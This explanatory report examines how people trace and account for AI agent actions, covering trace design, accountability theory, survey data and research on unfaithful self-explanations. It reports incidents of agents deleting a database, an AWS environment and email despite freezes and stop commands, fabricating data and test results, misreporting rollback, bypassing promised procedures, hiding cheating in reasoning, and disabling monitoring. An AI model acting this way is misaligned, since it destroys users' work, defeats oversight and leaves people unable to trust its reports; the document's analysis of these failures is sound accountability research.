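# Accountability and error correction when users cannot trace why an AI agent acted

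## What does it mean to trace an AI agent's action, and why is it hard?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps, for a person or a company. Agents edit files, send messages, change bookings and make payments. Tracing one of these actions means working back from the result to what produced it. Users often can do this only in part, or not at all. IBM's *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, warns that explanations and sources for an agent's actions may be imprecise or impossible to get, and that wrong explanations might lead people to trust the system too much.

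### How an agent works and what it records

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. It can produce a request to send an email, but the software around it, which developers call the harness, has to send it. The harness holds the passwords and permissions, and gives the model a list of tools it may ask for, such as a database query or an email account. When the model produces a request in the right format (a "tool call"), the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. This loop runs until the model gives a final answer or something stops it. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, identifies the tool call as the point where a model's output becomes an action.

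The model retains nothing between requests. Each time, it has only the text that the harness supplies, such as the original instruction, the results so far, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. This text and the notes are the agent's memory, and the design of the harness determines what stays in them. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, treats an agent as the harness and the model working together.

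Most harnesses also keep a trace, a step-by-step record of one run that includes its messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results. AAIF recommends putting the run at the top level, with each model call and tool call beneath it, and giving any second agent started during the run its own linked record. A complete trace can still mislead readers about the state of the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. Someone has to check the booking database to find out whether the reservation exists.

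### One email, three questions

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed details the company should have kept private.

To establish what happened, the company needs the facts in order: which records the agent read, what it got back, what the email contained, when the agent sent it, and to whom. A good trace supplies all of this.

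The email was technically permitted, since the harness did not block it. To determine whether the company's data policy also allowed it, someone needs the policy as well as the trace. Even knowing that every step was permitted may not be enough. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, imagines a record of forty-seven approvals that doesn't show where they lead.

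People who ask why an agent acted may want different things. Suppose the employee had typed "update the client on their account", an administrator had given the agent access to the whole customer table, and the agent's query returned two customers' records where the task needed one. A manager who asks why the agent sent the email probably wants to know the instruction and authority behind it, which are the employee's request and the administrator's grant of access. An engineer wants to know which earlier step led to it, which was the overbroad query. A researcher might ask why the model, given both records, produced a sentence about the wrong customer when it might have left that sentence out on another run. The researcher's answer lies in the model's internal computation, which an ordinary trace does not contain.

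The earlier step is hard to find because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. An investigator has to infer the connections. The trace of our email contains both customer records and the draft, but nothing links them. The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably fill this gap, because the model generated that text too, and it may not match what produced the action.

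The company can respond to many complaints without understanding the model's internal computation. For example, it can narrow the agent's database access and write to the customer whose details leaked. It needs to understand the computation if it wants to leave the access unchanged and be confident that the agent will not do the same thing again.

### Why a log is not accountability

Some writers on AI agents have borrowed a definition of accountability from the study of government. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be punishments, and Bovens deliberately leaves room for ombudsmen, who in many countries get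 people redress without being able to impose sanctions. But some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. Transparency alone doesn't meet the definition, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular body having to examine it.

In the email case, the forum could be the employee's manager, a regulator, or the customer whose details were misdirected. The actor has to be a person or organisation able to answer for the action and bear the consequences, but it is hard to determine which one when nobody can say why the agent acted. A log of sent emails is neither actor nor forum. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) applies Bovens to agents and concludes that a log may serve as evidence within the procedure but cannot replace it. The paper adds that an operator may hold a perfect technical trace while the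 affected person has had no notice, has no reference number for the action and does not know how to seek a correction.

According to Nian and colleagues, a system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct its actions, check them against rules and attribute them. They divide this into five conditions, and a simple omission can make a log fail them. Suppose a company requires an employee to approve any email containing customer data. The log holds the full text of every email and the second at which it was sent, but it was designed without a field for approvals, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can check the rule from the record, however many events it holds.

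Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That seems right if accountability requires explaining and justifying conduct as well as facing consequences, as it does for Bovens. A company that kept no records could still accept the blame for its agent's actions and face the consequences, but it could not explain or justify them. The two views differ more on whether auditability is enough. Nian and colleagues count accountability as within reach once an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility, whereas for Bovens someone must still be able to make the responsible party answer.

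### How the trail gets lost

The most obvious reason an agent's actions are hard to trace is the length of the record. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction from a user led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100, along with about 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four such rounds, or nearly ten thousand words, and few people who delegate a task want to read that much about it. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they had little part in most of the choices that followed their request. Expert users are best placed to check the work, but they also have the most to read, at about 3,200 words per instruction compared with 600 for novices.

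People read summaries instead. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a concise result can hide the point where the decisive action occurred. The summary "I have emailed the client an account update" would be true in our case, but it would leave out the query that returned an extra customer. The agent often writes the summary itself, so the user is checking the agent's work against its own description.

An agent can lose an instruction during a long run, because a model can take in only so much text at once and the harness may condense or discard older material to make room. Huang recounts how a Meta researcher told her email agent to suggest deletions but take no action until she gave the word. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Such cases are hard to investigate because the user's chat history may still show the instruction even though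 the model's working text no longer included it. Unless the harness also saved that text, an investigator could easily conclude that the agent had read the instruction and disobeyed it.

When one agent hands work to another, the log may not show where the task began. In an example from Nian and colleagues, Agent A passes a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party add-on. The add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records Agent B's call, but not that Agent A started the task or that the system picked the add-on during the run. An auditor can see which component last handled the data but cannot tell on whose behalf it acted.

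The records are also split among companies. The email agent might use one firm's model, another's harness and a third's mail service, and each would hold part of the trace. Anthropic, a model maker, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group the separate requests it receives from customers' software into sessions. It sees single tool calls and cannot tell whether a financial trade its model ordered went through, though it can follow a run from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product. More evidence is lost when someone pastes an agent's output into a support ticket or report, because the information about how the agent produced it is usually not copied with it.

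Tracing is also hard because users don't supervise every step, and no engineer would want to change that entirely. An agent that stopped for approval before each step would keep its user well informed but save very little work. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox: agents become more useful as people watch them less, and accountability then depends more heavily on the records and controls that replace watching. Anthropic's usage data show people making this trade. Newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the whole. That interpretation is reasonable for someone sitting at a terminal, but it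 doesn't apply to agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, found six that could run this way with no human involvement during the task.

### How common the problem is

Most agent actions never give anyone a reason to ask why the agent took them. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million tool calls sampled from its public interface, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and it is unclear how many organisations could trace one if they had to.

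Nearly 80% of organisations deploying autonomous AI supposedly cannot trace in real time what their systems are doing, and only 28% can connect an agent's actions to a human "sponsor". Huang repeats both figures without naming their source. Both come from an online survey of 285 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit security organisation, ran in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

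According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% of respondents could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" in all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not do it at all, and 16% were unsure. Tracing an action to a human or system is slightly different from explaining why the agent took it.

The 80% does not match any answer in the published results. The survey asked whether organisations keep an inventory of their agents, and 21% had one that updates in real time, while another 32% had one that updates more slowly. Strata's write-up cited the 21% and then claimed that nearly 80% of organisations deploying autonomous AI cannot tell what those systems are doing, apparently by subtracting 21 from 100. Lacking a real-time inventory is a real weakness, but a company without one may still be able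 to follow what a given agent does, and 45% of the same respondents said they had end-to-end tracing of sessions. The respondents were also not all deploying agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 40% had agents in production. The 80% figure is best dropped. The 28% is usable if the report notes that it comes from a small sample in a survey that a vendor paid for.

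According to Strata, teams lend agents the logins of human employees, a finding that deserves more attention than either number. If the email agent works through an employee's account, the mail server's log will show that the employee sent the email, so anyone who relies on the log will answer the first of the three questions incorrectly.

Evidence about the products is firmer because anyone can check it. The Index covers 30 agents available by the end of 2025. Ten gave users detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed trace of the tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. They relied on documentation and demos and ran no tests,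 so they may have missed features that developers did not document.

Shi and DiFranzo studied a different set of sources, 63 research papers and public documents about agents, chosen for their detail. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only one clearly showed a way for a user or another affected person to challenge an action.

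## What happened when users could not tell what their agents had done?

In three incidents reported in 2025 and 2026, an agent destroyed something people needed, and they had to work out afterwards what had happened. The first incident has the fullest public record because the user posted about it almost every day.

### Replit's agent and the empty database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent made by Replit, a company that runs an online service for writing software. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, but he is not a programmer. He typed what he wanted and the agent wrote the code, which is known as vibe coding. He had asked for a front end (the pages and buttons that users see) for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

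*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) retraces Lemkin's posts day by day. By 12 July Lemkin was spending about 80% of his time clicking through the app to look for bugs. Apart from this, he had little to go on but the agent's reports, because he couldn't judge the code. On 13 July he noticed that the agent was adding invented people to the database and overwriting it without asking. On 16 July the agent admitted to making up test results. The next day, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that it kept "covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". He also said it had lied about a unit test, a small automatic check that one part of a program works.

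Lemkin had by then typed instructions declaring a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program. A file that the agent was supposed to follow also ruled out further changes without his explicit permission. On 18 July he found that the live database, which had held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, was empty. The agent hadn't volunteered this. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes Lemkin as writing that he "caught it when our batch processing failed". A job that needed the records had broken, and he pressed the agent to explain why.

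80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces some of the replies. In one, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in and that something must have cleared the data since. In another, it admitted running "db:push" without permission, a command that normally changes a database's structure to match the program. It said it had "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database, and had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, the tool behind it, had detected no changes.

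The confession does not explain the loss. If the database was already empty when the agent ran that command, something else had emptied it, perhaps an earlier command from the same agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and promised a postmortem to establish what happened. Lemkin posted screenshots but, as The Stack notes, not his precise prompts or the entire sequence of events, so outsiders can't reconstruct it. Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's own claim that it had panicked, which may not be a faithful explanation.

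Lemkin also wanted to know whether he could recover the data. The agent told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. On 19 July he posted that the agent was wrong and that "the rollback did work", as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

### The 4,000 invented people

In many retellings, the agent deleted the database and then invented about 4,000 users to hide the deletion. Huang tells it this way, and the Cybernews headline *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) gives the same impression.

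Lemkin's posts suggest a different order of events. He complained about invented people on 13 July, five days before he found the database empty. His remark about fake data "covering up bugs" dates from 17 July, so it can't refer to a deletion he discovered the next day. The figure of 4,000 comes from a video he posted on LinkedIn, and The Register lists those records as a separate error from the deletion.

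SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding* describes a pattern that may explain why the agent made them. An agent tries several times to get a feature working, fails, and then fabricates data that makes the feature appear to work. In one example, an agent creates thousands of fake user records because it cannot connect to the real database. This explanation fits the dates. An app that displays business contacts looks broken without any, and invented ones make it look finished.

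So the agent probably invented the records to cover up bugs, and the retellings have merged them with a separate complaint. Lemkin also wrote that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion, but none of his posts quoted in these reports connects the 4,000 records to the deletion. The quoted posts don't date the whole batch either, so the agent could have added some of the records later.

The fabrication came before the deletion, so Lemkin had a warning. For most of a week he had seen the agent overwrite the database and fill it with fictional people, and he was still working with the only copy of the data that the app used.

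### What Replit changed

SaaStr reports that Replit announced its main fixes within 72 hours. The most important was to give each app separate databases for development and production, the live version customers use. Until then, each app used one database for both by default, so the agent's experiments could affect live records. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that developers could already separate the two, but had to set this up themselves (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025). Lemkin hadn't known he needed to. A service that advertises to people who can't program should probably not have left that step to them.

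The spokesperson also promised that the agent now "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". SaaStr says, a little more cautiously, that the agent is restricted to the development database by default. Either way, the protection no longer depends on the model following an instruction. But it covers only databases that Replit provides, and the company advised developers to set their own access controls on any outside system they connect.

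Replit also improved its restore feature. A checkpoint, which is a saved state of the project, now includes the database and the conversation with the agent as well as the code, and users can restore it with one click. The company also gave the agent access to its internal documentation so that the agent could suggest a rollback when something went wrong.

In response to the broken freeze, Replit also added a planning-only mode, in which the user can discuss ideas with the agent but the agent cannot change the code or the database. This is only a partial fix, because a user who wants the agent to work on one part of the program and leave the rest alone still has to rely on instructions. Lemkin had already given such instructions, by his count, eleven times in capital letters. On 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and he reported that seconds later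 the agent broke his latest freeze. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode truly enforces one.

The Stack considers "production" too grand a word for a hastily built pet project, and nobody seems to have suffered lasting harm. The case is still useful because Lemkin published his beliefs at each stage, including those that turned out to be false.

### Amazon's 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending, went down in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had caused the outage. The sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software runs. Amazon published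 a rebuttal the next day, and GeekWire compared the two accounts.

| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let an AI agent resolve a problem without human intervention | User error: someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of access permissions |
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | No description |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
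| Effect | Small, but "entirely foreseeable" | One service in one of 39 regions, and no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | A second recent outage also involved AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

These accounts conflict less than the rebuttal's tone suggests. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push a change. This time it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and a human error had made those permissions broader than expected. A person may have misconfigured the role, and Kiro may then have chosen to delete the environment.

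The dispute over the second incident was also narrower than it first appeared. Amazon's post called the claim "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS. The Financial Times had already reported Amazon's position that the incident did not affect a "customer-facing AWS service".

Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. An engineer with the same role would also have had permission to delete the environment, but might not have done so. Amazon's explanation therefore covers only why the deletion was possible. Whether such a case counts as a failure of the AI is a separate dispute. Neither side has explained why Kiro chose deletion over a smaller repair, or published the exact request the engineers gave it. Neither account describes what the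 engineers could see during those 13 hours, or how they traced the fault to the role.

Both accounts also have weaknesses. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation about settings. The employees were anonymous, and readers can't tell how close they were to the work. An incident report with the relevant part of the trace could settle most of the disagreement. Amazon has an internal review procedure called Correction of Error, but its post gives the conclusion without the evidence.

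Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with other safeguards that it did not specify. Peer review should make it harder for one engineer's overbroad permissions to pass unnoticed to an agent. In March 2026 the company published a second rebuttal, about outages on its shopping site. It acknowledged that one of those incidents involved AI tools, but again blamed user error, which its systems had allowed to spread further than they should have. Corey Quinn, a longtime critic of AWS, wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the company's communications had by then moved from "informing" to "coping".

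### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

Yue, the Meta researcher whose email agent lost her instruction to wait, was using OpenClaw. Huang places the incident at around the same time as the AWS outage. When the bulk deletions began, Yue sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the program by hand.

Huang does not describe how the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. A common cause is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the older text, discards the original, and continues from the summary. An inbox can easily be long enough to make this necessary. A summary of Yue's session might have accurately recorded that she wanted her inbox cleaned up and that the agent had gone through several hundred messages and picked out many for deletion. But if the summary left out her order to wait, the model would from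 then on have been working from text that described a cleaning job and a list of messages to delete.

Yue had stated the restriction only in a sentence, and once that sentence was lost, nothing else in the system enforced it. The agent needed access to the email account to sort messages, and that access evidently let it delete them too. The harness could have blocked every deletion until Yue pressed a button.

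It is less clear why her stop commands failed. A typed "stop" is also just text, and it has no effect until the harness passes it to the model. Some harnesses hold new messages until the current round of actions has finished. Or the model may have received the commands and continued anyway. Terminating the program worked because it shut down the harness.

Huang compares Yue's case with Lemkin's and rightly concludes that neither interface treated the user's constraint as durable. But the two constraints may have failed in different ways. Yue's instruction disappeared, but Lemkin's was in a file, and the agent quoted it back to him after the database was empty. If that text was also in the model's context when it ran the command, a better memory would have helped Yue but not Lemkin. Both would have been safer if the harness had blocked the action.

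Huang reports no change to OpenClaw after the incident, and does not say how many messages Yue lost or whether she recovered them.

### What delayed the corrections

People could repair the damage without knowing why the agent had acted. Lemkin got his data back while the cause of the deletion was still unclear, and Replit separated the databases within days. Yue stopped the deletions by shutting down the program.

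Yue knew what was going wrong while it was happening, but she had no stop control that worked from her phone. She could have retyped her instruction if she had known that it had dropped out of the agent's memory, but this might not have helped, because her other messages were having no effect. There is no published figure for how long the problem lasted.

The interruption at Amazon lasted 13 hours, and public accounts don't show how much of that time went into finding the cause. Even engineers who know immediately that an agent has deleted an environment still have to rebuild it. The most helpful information was available before the outage, in the role's settings. If someone had compared the role's permissions with what the engineers expected, Kiro would probably have had to wait for its two approvals.

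Missing information did the most harm in Lemkin's case. The problem with invented data lasted at least four days, from 13 to 17 July, while he relied on test results the agent reported to him. He needed results that the agent had no part in reporting. He discovered the deletion because a job had failed, which he could see for himself.

The false statement about rollback delayed Lemkin by roughly another day, judging by the dates of his posts. The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already described rollback as covering "any database changes". Masad said the agent got this wrong because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Lemkin had not checked the guide either, and the agent's answer was detailed and sounded certain. The delay could have been much longer, since a user who believes the backups are gone has no reason to try restoring them. SaaStr acknowledges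 that the false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

Lemkin also had the agent write an apology, which it sent to the Replit team. He found the letter full of half-truths and said the first version left out the worst facts. Anyone at Replit who had used the letter as an incident report would have started from a misleading account. Lemkin later told Fortune that if it happened again, he would not take the agent's word about the deletion. He said he "would have challenged that and found out" it was wrong.

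## Can an agent's own explanation be relied on?

The easiest way to find out why an agent acted is to ask it, and almost any agent will answer immediately in plain language. When Lemkin asked, he got a confession along with the false statement about rollback. An agent's answer may well be true, but users can seldom tell from the wording, and models often leave out things that influenced them.

### Where the answer comes from

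When the employee asks the email agent why it sent that email, the model generates an answer from the text of the run, just as it generated the request to send the email. It does not look up a stored cause. Like any other reader, it can find in the trace that a query returned two customers' records and use this to construct a sensible explanation. If the harness has since dropped the relevant text, the model has to construct its explanation without it.

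A language model may sometimes have some access to its own workings, but nothing guarantees this for any given answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models have no access to the processes behind their own outputs, which makes real introspection unlikely. That is probably a little too strong, because Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found that models can sometimes report the content of an artificial pattern he had added to their internal activity, according to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

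It also matters when the model wrote the explanation. Many models write out reasoning before they act, and this text becomes part of the input from which they produce the tool call, so it can influence the action. In an agent it can influence later actions too. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, point out that agents store their reasoning in memory and reuse it, so one unsupported assumption can spread through a run. (They call reasoning faithful if the evidence supports each step. That is a different property from the one discussed here, since a badly supported assumption may be exactly what caused the action.)

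Written reasoning may still have little influence on what follows it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered or removed parts of a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Only some of the steps affected the answer. The reasoning had more influence on problems that needed a lot of computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. Issuing a delete command needs very little computation, so the reasoning written before it may have had little influence on it.

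Many products show users only a summary of the agent's reasoning, which can omit or obscure the part that mattered. An explanation the agent gives after acting is even weaker evidence, because it can't have influenced the action.

### How researchers test an explanation

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it states what actually produced the action. A reader can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful. Researchers test this by running the model twice, with and without an extra piece of text in the input, and checking whether the explanation accounts for any difference between the two decisions.

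*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness formally. Influence, I, is 1 if adding a piece of text changes the decision and 0 if it does not. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation cites that text and 0 if it does not. The explanation is faithful on this point when I = M. The score is the correlation between I and M over many examples. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention the added text exactly when it changed the decision, and a score near 0 means that mentions are unrelated to influence.

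Suppose researchers add "the client is in a hurry" to the employee's instruction, and the email agent skips a check it would otherwise have made. An explanation that mentions only company policy fails the test. But if the agent skips the check with or without the added sentence, an explanation that gives the hurry as the reason also fails.

The test has weaknesses, several of which Herrewijnen and colleagues describe. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed decision may be due to chance. Removing a comma can also change the answer. Researchers can reduce these problems by repeating each run many times, but the test still covers only the item they planted. An explanation could correctly mention the hurry and omit every other cause. A score measures how faithful a model's explanations are on average, so the employee can't use it to tell whether the explanation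 on the screen is faithful.

Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023. When they added text that suggested a particular answer, the models' answers shifted towards that answer, but their reasoning did not mention the added text. In 2025, Anthropic researchers similarly tested reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, using six kinds of hint. When a model had used a hint, the rate at which its reasoning disclosed this was often below 20%. According to Šekrst, the researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

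### Influences that go unmentioned

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions, each containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like a technical label marking that answer as verified. Others were statements that a usually correct user believed it was right.

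When told simply to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate varied widely between models, even those from the same company. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0% of trials, Claude Opus 4 in 7.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. When a notice said that someone was monitoring the reasoning, the overall rate was 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

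The 20.7% figure is better evidence of how much of its input a model leaves unmentioned than of how often its explanations are unfaithful. Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and under the definition above an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint that had no effect. Someone reading the email agent's reasoning should not assume that it mentions everything in the customer's file that could have swayed the agent.

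Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies said they had. Mehta takes this as a sign that the models had seen the hints all along and chosen not to report them. But such replies don't establish whether I was 0 or 1, or whether the models chose to leave the hints out. The original question and its hint were still in the text when the models answered the follow-up, so they could have found the hint only then, and the wording of the follow-up indicated what to look for.

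When Mehta instructed the models in advance to check for hints and report them, they did so in every trial of the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. Some of these false reports may be an artefact of the scoring. Mehta's software looked for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so if it scored these trials too, it could have counted a reply that there was no hint as a report of one. The instruction also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow the misleading hints more often.

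Similarly, if an employee asks the email agent "did the client's angry tone affect what you wrote?", the agent may well say yes, but the employee will learn little from that answer.

### Reports that change with the wording

Agents also report on how a task is going. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether these reports stay the same when the wording around the agent changes but the task does not. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and made a new demand each time. With each tool call, they also had to describe their current state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 to 7. Szeider treats these ratings only as output and makes no claim about feelings.

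In some runs the models could also call a tool that supposedly cleared "processing strain" and restored them to a baseline, but only returned a message saying so. The ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points between the call to this tool and the next call. In one example, Gemini went from "stuck", rated 6, to "ready to continue", rated 4. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had a smaller effect, and none on Claude Opus 4.5. None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task.

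Most of the effect came from the tool's description. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points. Two of the four models still showed the effect when instructed to ignore such language and report only on the task.

This experiment concerns reports of a state, not reasons for an action. Szeider acknowledges that the ratings might have been accurate, if the wording changed something inside the model and the model reported that change. This possibility makes no difference to a user who wants to know whether the work is progressing, because an agent that reports being "ready to continue" may be no closer to finishing.

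### Promises compared with tool-call logs

An agent's statement about what it did or will do is easier to check than its reason, because the harness records tool calls separately from what the model writes. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) used these records to compare agents' promises with their conduct. In a typical task, the user told the agent to open each file individually, without scripts or helper agents. The agent agreed, then processed fifty files with a single batched call.

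Under the default set-up, six models followed the required procedure in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it in all ten of its sessions but bypassed it each time. The models, which also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were old by late 2026, so this result may not apply to current ones. Compliance also varied by task. The models complied 97% of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail, but only 4% when it was to mask private data.

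Shin blames training that rewards what a model writes regardless of what it does. The available tools also affected compliance, which rose from zero to about 75% on the file task when Shin removed the tools that let the agent delegate the work. A developer who needs the agent to open every file should probably remove those tools rather than rely on the agent's agreement to do so.

Nine people who read the agents' text without the logs correctly identified none of the fifteen sessions in which the agent had complied. Shin also offers a proof that no reader, human or machine, could do better, based on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that no analysis of a message can extract information the message does not contain. The proof applies only where the text would read the same whether or not the agent had complied. But Shin's benchmark plants errors in the files to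 check whether an agent opened them, and an agent that describes such an error gives its reader some evidence that it did. The advice to check the log is sound even where the proof does not apply.

Newer systems still need this check. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had falsely denied an action, and the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

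### Whether unfaithful explanations are still useful

Some researchers conclude that an agent's explanation of its action should not count as evidence of what caused the action. Šekrst compares written reasoning to a press release issued after the decision. Training rewards models for giving reasons that people find acceptable, so an explanation is likely to be convincing whether or not it is true. On this view, a wrong explanation can be worse than none, because people stop looking for the cause once they have an answer.

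*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) supports this with a narrower task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were fluent and took little compute to produce, but they were only weakly faithful. Methods that analyse the model from outside gave substantially more reliable explanations but needed far more compute. The self-explanations were sometimes less faithful when the model's decision was wrong, which is when people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

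Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, much as a doctor might weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis without caring how the software came up with it. They also think explanations can help people debug or contest an agent's decision afterwards. They doubt that the usual tests measure faithfulness well enough to justify rejecting self-explanations.

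But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they want usefulness to complement faithfulness, not replace it. The doctor example also works because the doctor can compare the evidence with the patient's condition. A good argument for sending an email, however, doesn't show why an agent actually sent it.

The remaining disagreement is about how much a person can check. Suppose the email agent reports that it included the second customer's details because its query returned both records and because it judged the details relevant to the update. An engineer can confirm the query in the trace within a minute and then fix it, so that part of the explanation is useful even if the model only reconstructed it from the log. Nothing in the trace will confirm the judgement of relevance, so it should not go into an incident report as a finding.

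Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, recommend doing this systematically, by linking each stated intention to the tool call and result that followed and flagging any mismatch. Ellmer, the system in the entity-resolution study, uses the model's own unreliable explanation as a starting point for the more computationally intensive outside methods. This reduced their running time without making their results worse.

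An agent's written reasoning deserves more weight when it reveals a problem. If an agent writes that it will hide an error from the user and then hides it, an investigator has good reason to take the text seriously. Reasoning that shows no problem is much weaker evidence that there was none. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) consider monitoring this text imperfect but promising, and warn that it may be fragile. Developers could make it less reliable by training the reasoning itself to look good. In an experiment that Šekrst describes, agents trained too hard in this way kept cheating on their tasks but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

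That fragility has become a more immediate concern. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

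### Reading the model's internal activity

Between reading its input and producing its next word, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These are closer to the causes of an action than anything the model writes, but nobody can read them directly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried for years to break models down into parts people could understand. In December 2026 he announced that the team was now concentrating on nearer-term safety work, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. He writes that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

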